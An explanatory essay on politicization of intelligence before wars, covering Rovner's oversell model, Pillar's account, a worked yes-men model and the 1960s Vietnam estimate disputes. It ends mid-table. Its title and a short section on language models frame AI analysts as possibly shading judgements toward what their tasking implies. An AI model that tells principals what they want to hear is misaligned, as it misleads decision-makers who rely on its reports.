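# Politicization of intelligence before wars, and whether AI analysts would resist it

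## What is politicization of intelligence?

Politicization of intelligence means manipulating an estimate so that it reflects what policymakers prefer. An estimate is a written judgement by intelligence analysts about something uncertain, such as the size of an adversary's army or what its leaders intend. In the United States the most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed judgement on a question; a Special NIE is one they write at short notice. The political scientist Joshua Rovner used this definition of politicization in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008) to compare six episodes from Vietnam to Iraq, and most writers on the subject use a similar one.

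Rulers have always had advisers who told them what they wanted to hear, but the phrase "politicization of intelligence" only began to appear in English-language books in the 1970s, according to *Politicization and Advantage* by the historian Michael Warner (2019). Warner ties its rise to the Vietnam War, when the public had come to expect intelligence agencies to serve the whole country, while the agencies reported to elected leaders and advised them on divisive issues. In 1992 Congress wrote into law that intelligence analysis should be objective and "independent of political considerations".

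### From the question to the leader's desk

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee usually requests an NIE, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence agencies, authorises it. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the DNI's body of senior analysts, can also start one without a request. In either case, the NIC writes terms of reference, which set out the key questions, assign the drafting and fix a timetable, and sends them to the agencies for comment.

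A preference can get in before anyone has looked at the evidence. The request that sets analysts to work is called the tasking, and its framing is the wording and assumptions, which may suggest the expected answer. In *What They Want to Hear*, Julia Curlee (2026) describes passing on a tasking from the White House in January 2025 to assess whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The question matched almost word for word the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, so it was clear which answer would be useful without anyone saying so.

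Asking the same question repeatedly can have the same effect. In *The Perils of Politicization* (2010), a handbook chapter that draws on his 28 years at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Paul Pillar gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, which kept asking for any link between Iraq and al-Qaida. Even analysts who answer each request scrupulously end up with much more material on one hypothesis than on its rivals.

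Agencies continuously collect intelligence through intercepts, satellite images and human sources, but someone decides which targets get the most effort. Curlee thinks this stage is also vulnerable to politicization, since an agency can pursue politically convenient targets and bury inconvenient streams of reporting. Analysts then draft their assessments. Pillar compares most of their judgements to a sliding lever, rather than the yes-or-no verdict outsiders tend to picture. Analysts judge, for example, how strong an army is, how close a regime is to a terrorist group, or how likely an attack is. A large estimate contains many such judgements, each resting on smaller ones about pieces of evidence, so shifting several of them slightly can change the whole estimate without anyone writing anything false. Analysts may also ask fewer questions about a hypothesis that suits the policymaker.

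Pillar describes managers applying a lopsided standard when they review drafts. A manager who expects trouble over an unwelcome paper asks tougher questions about it, demands more proof and sends it back more often than a welcome one. The result is biased even if every question is fair.

Next, collectors check how the draft uses their sources, and officials from all the agencies go through the text before the agency heads consider it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes this coordination as sometimes quite lengthy. For an estimate on terrorist threats to the US homeland, the Council held its first roundtables in October 2006 and had a draft ready for the coordination meetings the following May, according to the trade site OODA Loop.

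The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) gives the usual argument that involving many analysts should help protect against politicization. Analysts who answer to different cabinet secretaries examine the same question, so one agency can object to another's slant. But Pillar points out that when many people negotiate a text, influence over a few of them, or even one, can change what they all sign. In the Kennedy years, CIA director John McCone sent back a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it. Some months later, after events had borne out the first draft, he apologised to them.

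Politicization can also affect how a finished judgement is presented. The reader may not get past the first paragraph, and "true, except for these points" and "false, except for those" can be logically identical but leave opposite impressions, so analysts argue over which sentence comes first. Pillar considers presentation especially open to politicization, because changing it satisfies the policymaker and lets analysts tell themselves that they never gave up their view. The changes can also be very crude. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, an hour before a general was due to speak to the president, he sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks, and she printed what remained.

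### The forms it takes

Pillar distinguishes two forms of politicization: policymakers may use intelligence misleadingly in public without changing the analysts' judgement, or their preferences may change the judgement itself. Some writers use the word only for changed judgements. Public misuse still involves analysts because it relies on their authority. They end up vouching for each fact in a leader's speech but are not allowed to dispute the overall picture the leader draws from those facts. The two forms also overlap, since some of the most bitter fights over classified estimates have been about estimates that figured in a public argument.

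Within this division, Curlee distinguishes four forms:

- Direct manipulation: a superior demands a different conclusion, or installs people who will supply it. In 1967 the Johnson White House leaned on the CIA until it accepted the military's lower count of enemy forces in Vietnam.
- Indirect manipulation: nobody gives an order, but leaders signal what they want through repeated taskings, the choice of questions and who gets access. Curlee's example is the sustained pressure of the Nixon and Ford administrations for harsher estimates of Soviet nuclear forces.
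- Cherry-picking: leaders use only the reports that favour their policy and leave the analysts' own judgement untouched. Before the 2003 Iraq war a Pentagon office passed raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels.
- Retaliation: superiors punish people for a conclusion they have already reached. The Council found that Tren de Aragua had not entered the United States at the direction of Venezuela's president, and DNI Tulsi Gabbard removed its acting chair.

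The boundaries of politicization are contested. Rovner counts cherry-picking as neglect, a separate failing, unless leaders do it to show analysts which answers are acceptable. The classification therefore depends on motive, which is hard to establish. He also treats punishment as the threat behind direct manipulation, while Curlee treats it as a separate category. She has good reason to, since a public firing bears on every future estimate by the remaining analysts. She served in the White House she criticises and wrote to argue for reform, so she is not a neutral party. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and she grants that its review of a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real faults.

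A deeper disagreement is whether politicization must be intentional. Rovner quotes a CIA task force of the early 1990s that defined it as deliberate distortion. Pillar's account is wider and includes adjustments that the analysts would not recognise. The wider view seems more useful, because a distorted estimate misleads its reader just as much whether or not its writer noticed the distortion. Shading an estimate means moving it further towards a wanted answer than the evidence warrants, knowingly or not. A policymaker may know something that the analysts do not, and analysts who change their minds for that reason are doing their job, not shading the estimate.

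### Pressure from above, anticipation from below

Most people imagine politicization as top-down pressure, in which superiors use orders, repeated questions, rewards or punishments to push for an answer. In bottom-up anticipation, analysts infer what their readers would like and supply it without being asked, sometimes for the sake of their careers and sometimes without realizing it.

Scholars define these terms differently. Warner's "bottom-up" politicization also includes analysts who slant their work towards their own policy views. From 1965, for example, CIA economists argued that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam move arms through the port of Sihanoukville, and they held to this until 1970 despite accumulating evidence. An agency historian later found that some of the CIA participants had not wanted to give the military an excuse to widen the war, which is nearly the opposite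 of pleasing the boss. Rovner classifies "intelligence to please" as indirect manipulation because, in his account, leaders send tacit signals. If analysts infer a preference from a president's speeches, the case probably involves both a signal from the president and a guess by the analysts.

Pillar thinks this kind of awareness accounts for most politicization. He argues that open pressure on analysts is uncommon and not very effective, because it offends them and they know that any fair observer would take their side. Awareness requires no contact with policymakers, since anyone who follows the news can tell what a government hopes to hear about a country it is preparing to fight.

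Politicization is also much harder to detect when analysts guess what the government wants than when they receive an order, which leaves evidence such as a memo or a witness. To prove that the guess changed the estimate, one would need the version that the same analysts would have written under a government with no preference, and that document does not exist. Often a slight influence is enough, because the evidence is so evenly balanced. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had to decide whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later called it an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted an attack, and the analysts reported one. Later research suggests that they were wrong. Pillar offers this as a case in which mere awareness of the government's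 preference tipped a judgement. He may well be right, but with evidence so evenly balanced, analysts unaware of that preference might have reached the same conclusion half the time.

Then there are the papers that nobody writes, because analysts expect them to draw fire or to go unread. No archive holds those.

This argument is hard to disprove, because if shading from below leaves no trace, a lack of traces cannot count against it. Pillar's claim about how common such shading is rests on long experience rather than on a count. Warner concluded that nobody knows how prevalent his wider category is, but that is not evidence that it is rare.

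### What does not count

Analysts can be wrong without having slanted their analysis. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence held that Egypt would not fight without long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israel's leaders believed this too. Rovner calls this excessive harmony, meaning that the leaders and the intelligence service were each too satisfied with the other to challenge it.

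Error and flattery can be nearly impossible to tell apart after the fact. During the American Civil War, Allan Pinkerton ran intelligence for the Union general George McClellan and gave him ever higher counts of the Confederate army, which suited McClellan because he was reluctant to advance. Either Pinkerton's political ambition or his very bad counting method would be enough to explain the numbers.

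When leaders ignore a sound estimate, Rovner classes it as neglect, not politicization. In 1964 analysts challenged the domino theory, the belief that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow, but the Johnson administration kept using it to justify escalation. The analysts' judgement stayed as they had written it but had no effect.

Asking analysts hard questions is not politicization either. Leaders are entitled to ask for the evidence, to ask again, and to disagree. In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner objects to calling everyday contact between analysts and policymakers politicization, since agencies must work closely with policymakers to have any part in policy. Intelligence professionals have long argued about how closely.

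A demand for better work can look exactly like a demand for a different answer. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, edited drafts closely and sent them back for more work because, he said, the analysis was sloppy. Some analysts suspected that only hawkish papers would get past him, and began trying to predict what he would accept. Rovner presents both accounts without choosing between them. In 1976 the Ford administration let a panel of outside hardliners, known as Team B, write a rival to the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Although this could be seen as healthy competition, Rovner reads it as a message about what the next official estimate should conclude. *Breaking the ONE* (2022) acknowledges that this is the usual reading, but places the episode within a much longer dispute over how the agencies should produce estimates.

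Rovner's test for politicization is fairly strict. The best evidence is a paper trail of policymakers pressing for particular findings, but this is rare. Without one, he requires three things together: accusations from several sources, a break with the agencies' normal methods, and an estimate from which someone has removed warranted doubt or dissent. The test should work reasonably well when policymakers apply pressure. It will miss a good deal of politicization in which analysts adjust their findings to what they think policymakers want, because several people must have noticed and complained.

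A strict definition has some merit, because people can accuse others of politicization for political reasons. Warner argues that opponents of a policy have used the charge to discredit the policy, and that a definition that covers any loss of objectivity encourages them to do so. He would limit the term to shading findings to support leaders' preferences.

### Language models and prompts

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it begins to write: the user's question, any standing instructions from the organisation that runs it, attached documents, and the conversation so far. The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time.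 An AI analyst is a language model that someone uses to draft, test or summarise intelligence judgements. It receives both its tasking and its framing through the prompt.

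## Why do leaders press analysts, and why do analysts shade estimates unasked?

Rovner argues, in what he calls the oversell model, that leaders bend estimates when they need them to win an argument at home. He starts by asking why leaders would bother, since a leader who dislikes an estimate can ignore it. No law obliges a president to read what analysts write, and most leaders arrive in office with advisers and foreign contacts of their own. Pressing analysts to change their conclusions also risks a scandal that ignoring them would avoid.

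### The oversell model

The process begins when a leader commits publicly to a policy. A president who has told the country that a war is going well will look weak if he backs down. An estimate that contradicts him will also make him look irrational if he carries on.

If everyone approves of the policy, the leader can live with the contradiction. It becomes a problem when he also faces what Rovner calls a critical constituency, a domestic group that can damage the policy or his career. Voters can remove him, his party can withhold money or back a rival, and the legislature can cut budgets or refuse to ratify a treaty. A single-issue lobby can do a lot of harm for its size because its members care intensely about their issue and will work hard for it.

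To quieten such critics, the leader tries to show that everyone who knows the facts agrees with him. Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this because they hold secrets that critics cannot inspect and have a reputation for staying out of politics. Rovner gives an example from 2006, when newspapers put two leaked assessments of the Iraq war on their front pages. One concluded that US forces had little control over a large area west of Baghdad, and the other that the war was helping terrorists to recruit. Both conclusions were already familiar, but the assessments were newsworthy because they showed that official analysts agreed.

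Honest estimates don't help a leader much in selling a policy. Foreign governments hide their weapons and can change their plans, so analysts hedge, and agencies that disagree record their dissent. The leader wants neither the hedges nor the dissents and worries that both will leak, so he presses the agencies to use firmer language and present a united front. Rovner told SMU in an interview that the short-term damage is unrealistic confidence, with analysts stating findings firmly even when their information is patchy.

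Rovner's model also predicts how leaders will apply pressure. He expects them to demand changes outright when they have made a specific commitment and face strong opposition, because they don't have time to wait for hints to work. When the commitment is weaker or the critics are milder, they can hint at what they want. He expects them to install friendly officials mainly when the public is not paying attention, because doing so during a public dispute would look like an obvious attempt to rig the answer.

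### Testing the model

Rovner says it would count against his argument if leaders bent estimates without having committed themselves publicly or without facing organised opposition, or if they applied heavy pressure on issues that hardly anyone follows. He then compares his six episodes in pairs.

The two Vietnam cases fit this explanation best. In 1964 President Johnson had avoided a firm commitment on Vietnam and faced no organised opposition, and he ignored the analysts who doubted the domino theory. By 1967 he had committed himself to a war of attrition and an antiwar movement had formed, and this time the White House pressed the CIA over its estimates of enemy numbers. Neither the president nor the organisation of the agencies had changed, so neither can explain the difference.

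President Nixon's case is harder to explain with the model. He despised the CIA, partly because he suspected it had encouraged the myth of a Soviet missile lead, which he blamed for his defeat in the 1960 election. According to one popular theory, politicization comes from closeness, because analysts who work alongside policymakers absorb their views or become easier to cajole. By that theory Nixon should have left the CIA alone, and he mostly did until 1969, when he campaigned for a missile defence system. His administration argued that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, would soon let Moscow destroy American missiles in a first strike. CIA analysts doubted this. As opposition in Congress grew, the administration pressed intelligence officials to change their estimate and had the CIA's director appear in public with the Secretary of Defense.

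The events of 1976 count against another theory, that agencies bend when they depend on the leader for money or protection. Congressional investigations of unlawful spying had left the agencies badly in need of White House protection. By that theory, they should have faced their worst pressure that year, but it was gentler than in 1969. President Ford, whom Ronald Reagan was challenging from the right for the Republican nomination, abandoned his policy of easing tension with Moscow and let the hardliners of Team B write a rival estimate, but nobody tried to coerce the official drafters.

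The 1976 episode is also a problem for Rovner, because his model predicts direct pressure there. He attributes Ford's milder approach to a private plan to return to arms control if he won the election. That may well be true, but the model counts only public commitments, and Rovner concedes that it cannot fully explain Ford's choice.

The choice of cases is a more general problem. Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Roundtable 10-15*, a set of reviews of a book about surprise attacks, point out that almost all studies of intelligence failure look only at failures. A factor present in every failure may also be present in many successes. Leaders bent the estimate in five of Rovner's six episodes. Cases of politicization can test his claim that a public commitment and a critical constituency are both necessary for it, but they cannot show how often leaders with a contested policy leave the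 analysts alone, and most elected leaders have a contested policy most of the time. The changes within each presidency help somewhat, since Johnson, Nixon and Ford all pressed harder after their political position changed.

Rovner left out two possible cases. British scholars had suggested to him that Margaret Thatcher pressed her government's Joint Intelligence Committee in the early 1980s, but he could not verify it. He also excluded the complaints of CIA analysts under Reagan because he could not tell whether politicization had occurred. His conditions are also somewhat open to interpretation. Polls measure how closely the public follows an issue, but deciding when a party or legislature has become a threat takes historical judgement. And since he allows that leaders may start hinting before they make an announcement, pressure that comes before a commitment is only partial evidence against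 his account.

The objection that seems most serious to me is that a public commitment gives the leader a motive to press analysts but also shows them what the leader wants, so they may shade estimates unasked. Pillar describes no pressure on analysts over Cuba in 1962. The Kennedy administration had publicly played down the chance that Moscow would put nuclear missiles on the island, and the heads of the intelligence agencies, who knew that any other judgement would be unwelcome, estimated that it probably would not. Even if analysts did all the shading unasked, estimates would still shift just after leaders made controversial commitments, as the oversell model predicts, so the timing cannot distinguish the two explanations. Direct evidence of pressure can, and Rovner and Pillar agree that officials applied pressure over Vietnam in 1967.

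### What an analyst stands to lose

An analyst can suffer for an unwelcome estimate even if nobody has made a threat. Pillar describes penalties that range from a cutting remark, through a reputation for not being a team player, to exclusion from meetings and the loss of a job. Senior officers feel these most because they deal with policymakers face to face. The effect spreads to their subordinates because everyone in an intelligence service measures success partly by whether policymakers like and use its work. Analysts value compliments from senior officials, which in Pillar's experience go mostly to papers that support current policy.

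For intelligence chiefs, access to the leader matters as much as rank. A chief whom the president stops inviting to meetings cannot inform any decision, so softening one judgement to be heard on the next can seem responsible. Rovner cites a former chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee who warned that the excitement of joining the "magic circle" around a leader in a crisis makes objectivity impossible. A chief who helps carry out a policy also gains a stake in its success. When CIA director George Tenet helped broker an Israeli-Palestinian security understanding in 1998, some commentators asked whether he could still judge it objectively.

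Pillar adds that an intelligence service can deliver only so many unwelcome judgements. Each one makes the next riskier, and so does each conspicuous mistake. He uses this to explain why McCone sent back the pessimistic Vietnam draft in the Kennedy years. The mistaken estimate on Cuba had weakened McCone's standing at the White House a few months earlier, a reason that anyone looking only for pressure over Vietnam would have missed.

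Analysts also need a security clearance to work in their field, and Curlee points out that the government can revoke one almost at will. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the clearances of dozens of current and former officials, in some cases over public statements made years earlier. An analyst who watches this learns that she can lose her livelihood over a judgement long after she has left the service.

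Analysts may try to please a superior other than a president. Rovner cites George Allen, an intelligence official during the Vietnam War, who recalled that military analysts in the early 1960s had orders to write "Headway Reports" that contained only signs of progress. During the Cold War, Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of Soviet missile forces than other agencies did, when the Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. The historian John Prados concluded that promotion went to those who served their organisation's interests.

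Leaders can also appoint people who share their views instead of pressing analysts, and Rovner thinks this is more common. A new chief with similar views can replace uncooperative subordinates, and everyone else notices who gets promoted. Such efforts can fail, as when the British military tried during the Second World War to fill the Joint Intelligence Committee with officers who took a hawkish view of the Soviet Union. The Foreign Office moved towards the military's view anyway once it saw how the Soviets behaved in Eastern Europe.

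Selection can bias estimates even if every analyst is honest. Suppose ten analysts sincerely disagree about an enemy's strength, and the chief promotes the three whose figures suit the policy. Those three still write what they believe, but the agency's estimates shift toward the policy, and every analyst could truthfully deny shading them.

Analysts make much of the adjustment before a draft leaves their desks. According to Pillar, analysts who know that managers will question unwelcome papers more harshly begin to apply the same double standard to their own evidence. He also describes a concession made through wording alone. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted the agencies to say that Moscow was behind international terrorism. After laborious negotiation, the estimate said that Moscow supported revolutionary movements that had used terrorist methods, not that it supported terrorist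 groups as such. This was enough for the administration to claim that intelligence backed it.

### A theory of yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in "A Theory of Yes Men" (1993) that subordinates can have a reason to agree even with a superior who sincerely wants the truth.

In his model, a firm wants a worker to investigate something but cannot check her answer against the facts. The manager therefore investigates too, also imperfectly, and the firm rewards the worker for reporting something close to what the manager found. This works well as long as she has no idea what he found. Her best guess at his result is then her own result, so she investigates carefully and reports honestly. If she picks up a hint of the manager's opinion, she can earn a larger reward by shading her report towards it.

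An invented example shows how far she would lean. An analyst's own evidence points to 50 enemy brigades, and from remarks in meetings she believes her superior thinks there are 30. The error variance, or average squared error, is 1 for her evidence, 1 for the superior's evidence and 0.25 for her guess at the superior's view. (Only the ratios matter, so the typical errors could be 10, 10 and 5 brigades.) She has a flat prior, meaning that she thought every number equally likely before she saw any evidence. The best way to combine two independent figures is to weight each by one divided by its error variance.

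Suppose first that she wants the true number of brigades. Her own figure has a variance of 1. The figure of 30 can be wrong because the superior's evidence is wrong or because she has misread him, so its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Her best estimate is

(50/1 + 30/1.25) ÷ (1/1 + 1/1.25) = 74 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 41.

Now suppose that her pay depends on matching the superior. She is then trying to predict his figure, and the number of brigades matters only as a clue to it. Her evidence predicts his figure with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, because both of them may have erred, while her guess at his view has a variance of only 0.25. She reports

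(50/2 + 30/0.25) ÷ (1/2 + 1/0.25) = 145 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 32.

The move from 50 to 41 is a warranted update, a change justified by the information in another person's view, while the further move from 41 to 32 is shading. If the superior has only a wish and no evidence, his 30 provides no information about the enemy, so the right answer is 50 and any movement towards his figure is shading.

| What the analyst is trying to do | What lies behind the superior's 30 | Report |
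|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of brigades | Evidence of his own | about 41 |
| Match the superior | Evidence of his own | about 32 |
| Estimate the number of brigades | Only a wish | 50 |

An outsider who saw a draft estimate fall from 50 to 41 could not tell whether the analyst had done her job or given in to pressure, because that depends on what her superior knew. Often the analyst cannot tell either, because a senior official may have heard something from a foreign minister or may just be confident.

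Her agreement also hurts the superior. If he takes her 32 for independent evidence as good as his own, he averages it with his 30 and settles on 31. If she had given him her own figure of 50, he would have reached 40. Pillar describes policymakers making the same mistake when they take intelligence that their own views have influenced as confirmation of those views. Even the honest 41 could mislead the superior, because it already includes his opinion, which he would then count twice. She would do better to tell him both what her evidence shows on its own and what she concludes overall.

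A shrewd superior cannot simply correct for flattery either. The report of 32 gives a weight of one-ninth to her evidence and eight-ninths to her guess at his view. To recover her evidence, he could multiply the report by nine and subtract eight times his own figure, but this would also multiply the error in her guess by eight. He would lose most of what she knew, because the recovered figure would have an error variance of 1 + 64 × 0.25 = 17, compared with 1 for her original evidence.

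The firm in Prendergast's model can get more honesty by tying pay less closely to agreement with the manager, but the worker then has less reason to investigate. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how common yes men are. It also assumes that nobody can check the answer. Wars eventually reveal how many brigades the enemy had, but often only after analysts have been promoted. The manager in Prendergast's model wants accuracy, whereas a leader in Rovner's model wants support, which gives analysts even more reason to agree.

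### When people know their audience

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the same problem experimentally. For "Accountability and Complexity of Thought" (1983), he asked people to write down their thoughts on three controversial social issues and then rate their attitudes on scales. He told one group that their answers would stay anonymous. Three other groups expected to justify their views, one to someone described as liberal, one to someone described as conservative, and one to someone whose opinions they weren't told.

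People shifted their answers towards the views they expected their listener to hold, whether liberal or conservative. Having to answer to someone made them think harder only when they did not know that person's views. With no position to move towards, they thought about the issues in more complex ways than any other group, recognising several sides of a question and working out how these related to each other.

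Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger extended the design in 1989 by also varying whether people stated their attitudes before or after writing down their thoughts. People who had already stated their attitudes and expected to justify them spent most of their effort defending them. An analyst with a published estimate is in a similar situation. Rovner argues that politicized agencies become attached to their conclusions and filter out new information, though he blames this more on pressure from policymakers than on the analysts' own commitment.

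The participants were not intelligence officers, and they gave opinions on social questions with no agreed right answer. Some may only have been polite to a stranger they expected to meet. Professional analysts have training and a code of objectivity that discourage such shifts, but they also have careers at stake, which Tetlock's participants did not. The experiments show that people shift towards a known audience's views without being asked, but not how far a CIA analyst would shift on a count of brigades.

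Prendergast and Tetlock, using different methods in different fields, both found that people start to shade their judgments when they know what their superior or audience thinks. Analysts can hardly avoid knowing, because they need some idea of what policymakers are considering to do useful work.

### How small edits add up

In a large organisation, an estimate can shift a lot even if no single person shades it by much. Suppose an analyst sends up an unshaded estimate of 50 brigades when leaders want 30. Four reviewers handle it in turn, and each closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first lowers the estimate to 48, the second to 46.2, the third to about 44.6 and the fourth to about 43.1. Together they have closed about 34% of the original gap. Seven such reviewers would close more than half.

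Each reviewer could defend his edit as reasonable caution, given how uncertain the evidence is. None of them cut more than 2 brigades from the estimate, and only someone who compared the first draft with the last would see that nearly 7 had gone. Independent mistakes in both directions would tend to cancel out, which is one reason for having several reviewers. Here the cuts add up because every reviewer knows what the leader wants, and that knowledge pushes their doubtful calls in the same direction.

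### Analysts who fear for their lives

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that democracies get better military intelligence than autocracies because their bureaucracies are less politicized, whereas autocrats staff their services with cronies. Rovner disagrees, arguing that dictators distort estimates through fear but that elected leaders distort them too, because they have voters and critics to satisfy. He shows convincingly that democracies politicize intelligence, but none of his six cases is an autocracy, so he cannot show which kind of government has the worse problem.

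The obvious example of fear is the Soviet Union in 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Rovner notes that Stalin had a personal stake in disbelieving them because he had engineered the non-aggression treaty with Hitler two years earlier. He also suspected the British of trying to drag him into the war, according to Rovner. A reviewer in Jervis and colleagues adds that Stalin's authoritarianism affected his staff and set off a cycle of misplaced confidence.

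It is hard to say how much of the failure came from subordinates who told Stalin what he wanted to hear. He rejected many warnings, so some people must have been willing to deliver them. Rovner calls it neglect when a leader ignores good reports. Four months after the invasion, Stalin accepted intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia and moved troops west to defend Moscow. Jervis and colleagues discuss this as a success for Soviet intelligence, but the news was welcome, so even a frightened officer would have been glad to deliver it.

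## What happened in the dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam?

American officials distorted two estimates on Vietnam in the 1960s, and declassified files show in unusual detail how they did it. The first, NIE 53-63, dates from April 1963, when the United States had about 10,000 military advisers in South Vietnam and had not yet sent infantry. The second, a Special NIE called SNIE 14.3-67, dates from November 1967, when American ground troops had been fighting for more than two years. The dispute over it therefore took place during the war and was about how well the war was going.

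### The draft that McCone sent back

In September 1962 the staff of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which then drafted NIEs, persuaded their reluctant superiors to take up Vietnam. They thought visible improvements were hiding a worsening position. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* describes what followed. He was a senior member of that staff and later wrote his study for the CIA's historians, so he is not a neutral witness, but he quotes both versions of the text.

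The superiors softened the draft, but in February 1963 it still warned of a struggle that would be "protracted and costly" at best. It listed poor morale, weak leadership and Communist agents inside the South Vietnamese army. McCone rejected it, complaining that its judgements differed too widely from those of "the people who know Vietnam best". Almost everyone he named was a senior policy official, and several were running the programmes the draft criticised.

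General Paul Harkins, the American commander in Saigon, wanted the analysts to acknowledge "steady and notable progress". The critics especially disliked a passage about South Vietnamese soldiers who mistreated villagers. General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, said he had received no such reports. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, objected that the analysts should not repeat charges that Radio Hanoi also made. Major General Victor Krulak did not doubt that the soldiers did this, but argued that people in East Asia accepted such brutality.

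George Carver, a staff member who would lead the CIA's side in 1967, defended the draft. Military analysts had told him that nearly every officer they interviewed after a tour in Vietnam confirmed the abuses, though such remarks seldom appeared in official correspondence. McCone was therefore sending the drafters to be corrected by the headquarters whose reporting they had learned to distrust.

The 17 April version opened with the judgement that "Communist progress has been blunted and that the situation is improving". Three weeks later antigovernment riots broke out in the city of Hue, and in November a coup overthrew South Vietnam's president.

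The officials had some good news to report, since South Vietnam's army had made real gains in 1962 with the help of American helicopters. But McCone had asked them to judge their own work, and he admitted this when he apologised. He also told President Kennedy that the estimate "indicated we could win", presenting the optimism he had asked for as the analysts' judgment.

### Who counts as an enemy soldier?

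By 1967 the argument was about the order of battle, the count of an enemy's forces by type and unit. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon under General William Westmoreland, kept the official one. It covered several kinds of people:

- Regular forces: North Vietnamese army units and the full-time units of the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in the south.
- Administrative services: the headquarters staff, medics and supply troops behind those units.
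- Guerrillas: local fighters in squads and platoons, who could operate away from their home villages.
- Self-defence militia: part-time village defenders, with a secret branch in areas that the South Vietnamese government held or contested.
- Political cadre: the officials who ran the Communists' shadow government.

Analysts broadly agreed on the number of regular troops. The dispute began over the "irregulars", MACV's term for the guerrillas and militia together. For years MACV had put their number at 100,000 to 120,000. George Allen, later one of the CIA's most experienced Vietnam analysts, had led the team that produced that figure in Saigon in early 1962, and he called it a "guesstimate".

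From 1965 US forces captured large numbers of enemy documents, and Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, worked through them. In September 1966 he circulated a paper that suggested at least doubling the estimate of enemy irregulars. He later complained in a memo for the record, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), that nobody in US intelligence had researched the irregulars between early 1962 and that month. Few of his colleagues accepted his highest totals, but most who worked on the question agreed that MACV's were much too low.

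| Who gave the figure | Total | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| MACV, May 1967 | 292,000 | All the categories, with irregulars near the 1962 figure |
| MACV, September 1967 | 298,000 | Higher figures for cadre and service troops, no militia |
| General Creighton Abrams, August 1967 | 420,000–431,000 | The new figures with the militia added |
| CIA, May 1967 | about 500,000, perhaps more | All the categories |
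| Adams, December 1966 | 600,000 | All the categories |

MACV's total rose by only 6,000 between May and September 1967, because large changes within it nearly cancelled out. The official count in May included 113,000 irregulars, 25,000 service troops and 39,000 political cadre, according to the CIA's *The Vietnam Situation* (1967), though MACV's new studies already suggested 190,000 to 200,000 irregulars. By September MACV had more than doubled the cadre to 85,000 and raised the service troops to 29,000, but it had also dropped the militia from the count, which left 65,000 guerrillas. If MACV had kept the 120,000 militia that its own analysts were then counting, it would have reported about 418,000.

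### The crossover point and the 300,000 ceiling

MACV was trying to win by attrition, and in mid-1967 it predicted that the war would soon reach a "crossover point", when the enemy would lose more men than he could replace. Reaching that point would be much less impressive if the enemy force were larger, because it would take longer to wear down. At a hypothetical net loss of 5,000 men a month, a force of 300,000 would last five years, and a force of 500,000 would last more than eight.

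Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, explained the political difficulty in a cable of 20 August. MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000, and including the militia would raise it above 420,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and he feared that reporters would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase. He recommended leaving the militia out of the forthcoming estimate. Abrams was right that the increase would come from a better count rather than a growing enemy, but officials could have explained that to reporters.

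His superiors had similar worries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, warned President Johnson that the press would seize on the earlier underestimate and revive talk of a "credibility gap" between official claims and the truth. After the dispute, Ambassador Ellsworth Bunker told the White House that a leak of the higher numbers would be "devastating". Rovner's oversell model predicts open pressure under these conditions.

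The limit was common knowledge among MACV's own analysts. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the section that produced the order of battle, told Allen in July that he personally agreed with a figure of 500,000. He said he could not use it because "our hands are tied; this is a command position", and the total had to stay within 300,000.

### Why Carver gave way

Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, wanted a single figure that every agency would accept. In June 1967 he called the dispute over the count the most important one about the war and told the analysts to settle it. When they could not, he sent Carver, now his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon with a team that included Adams.

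Carver cabled Helms on 10 September that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". He concluded that Westmoreland had given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" not to let the total exceed 300,000. The next day Westmoreland's intelligence chief, General Phillip Davidson, called MACV's figures a final offer and accused Carver of impugning his integrity. Robert Komer, who ran the civil side of the war effort under Westmoreland and was close to Johnson, objected that including a number for the militia would produce a "politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Allen later recalled that Komer told Carver over dinner, "Whatever the true O/B figure is, is beside the point."

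Within days Carver had agreed to leave the militia out. His memo to Bunker, *Agreement on Viet Cong Strength Figures* (1967), gives the terms as 224,000 to 249,000 troops, 75,000 to 85,000 political cadre, and a description of the irregulars without a number. He explained that MACV feared someone would use such a number out of context. Both sides also agreed that adding the troops to the cadre was meaningless, and Carver promised that Washington's publications would never print the sum.

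The CIA later listed the successive figures side by side in *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), which it wrote to answer Adams's public charges.

| | Washington draft, August | MACV | Saigon agreement | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
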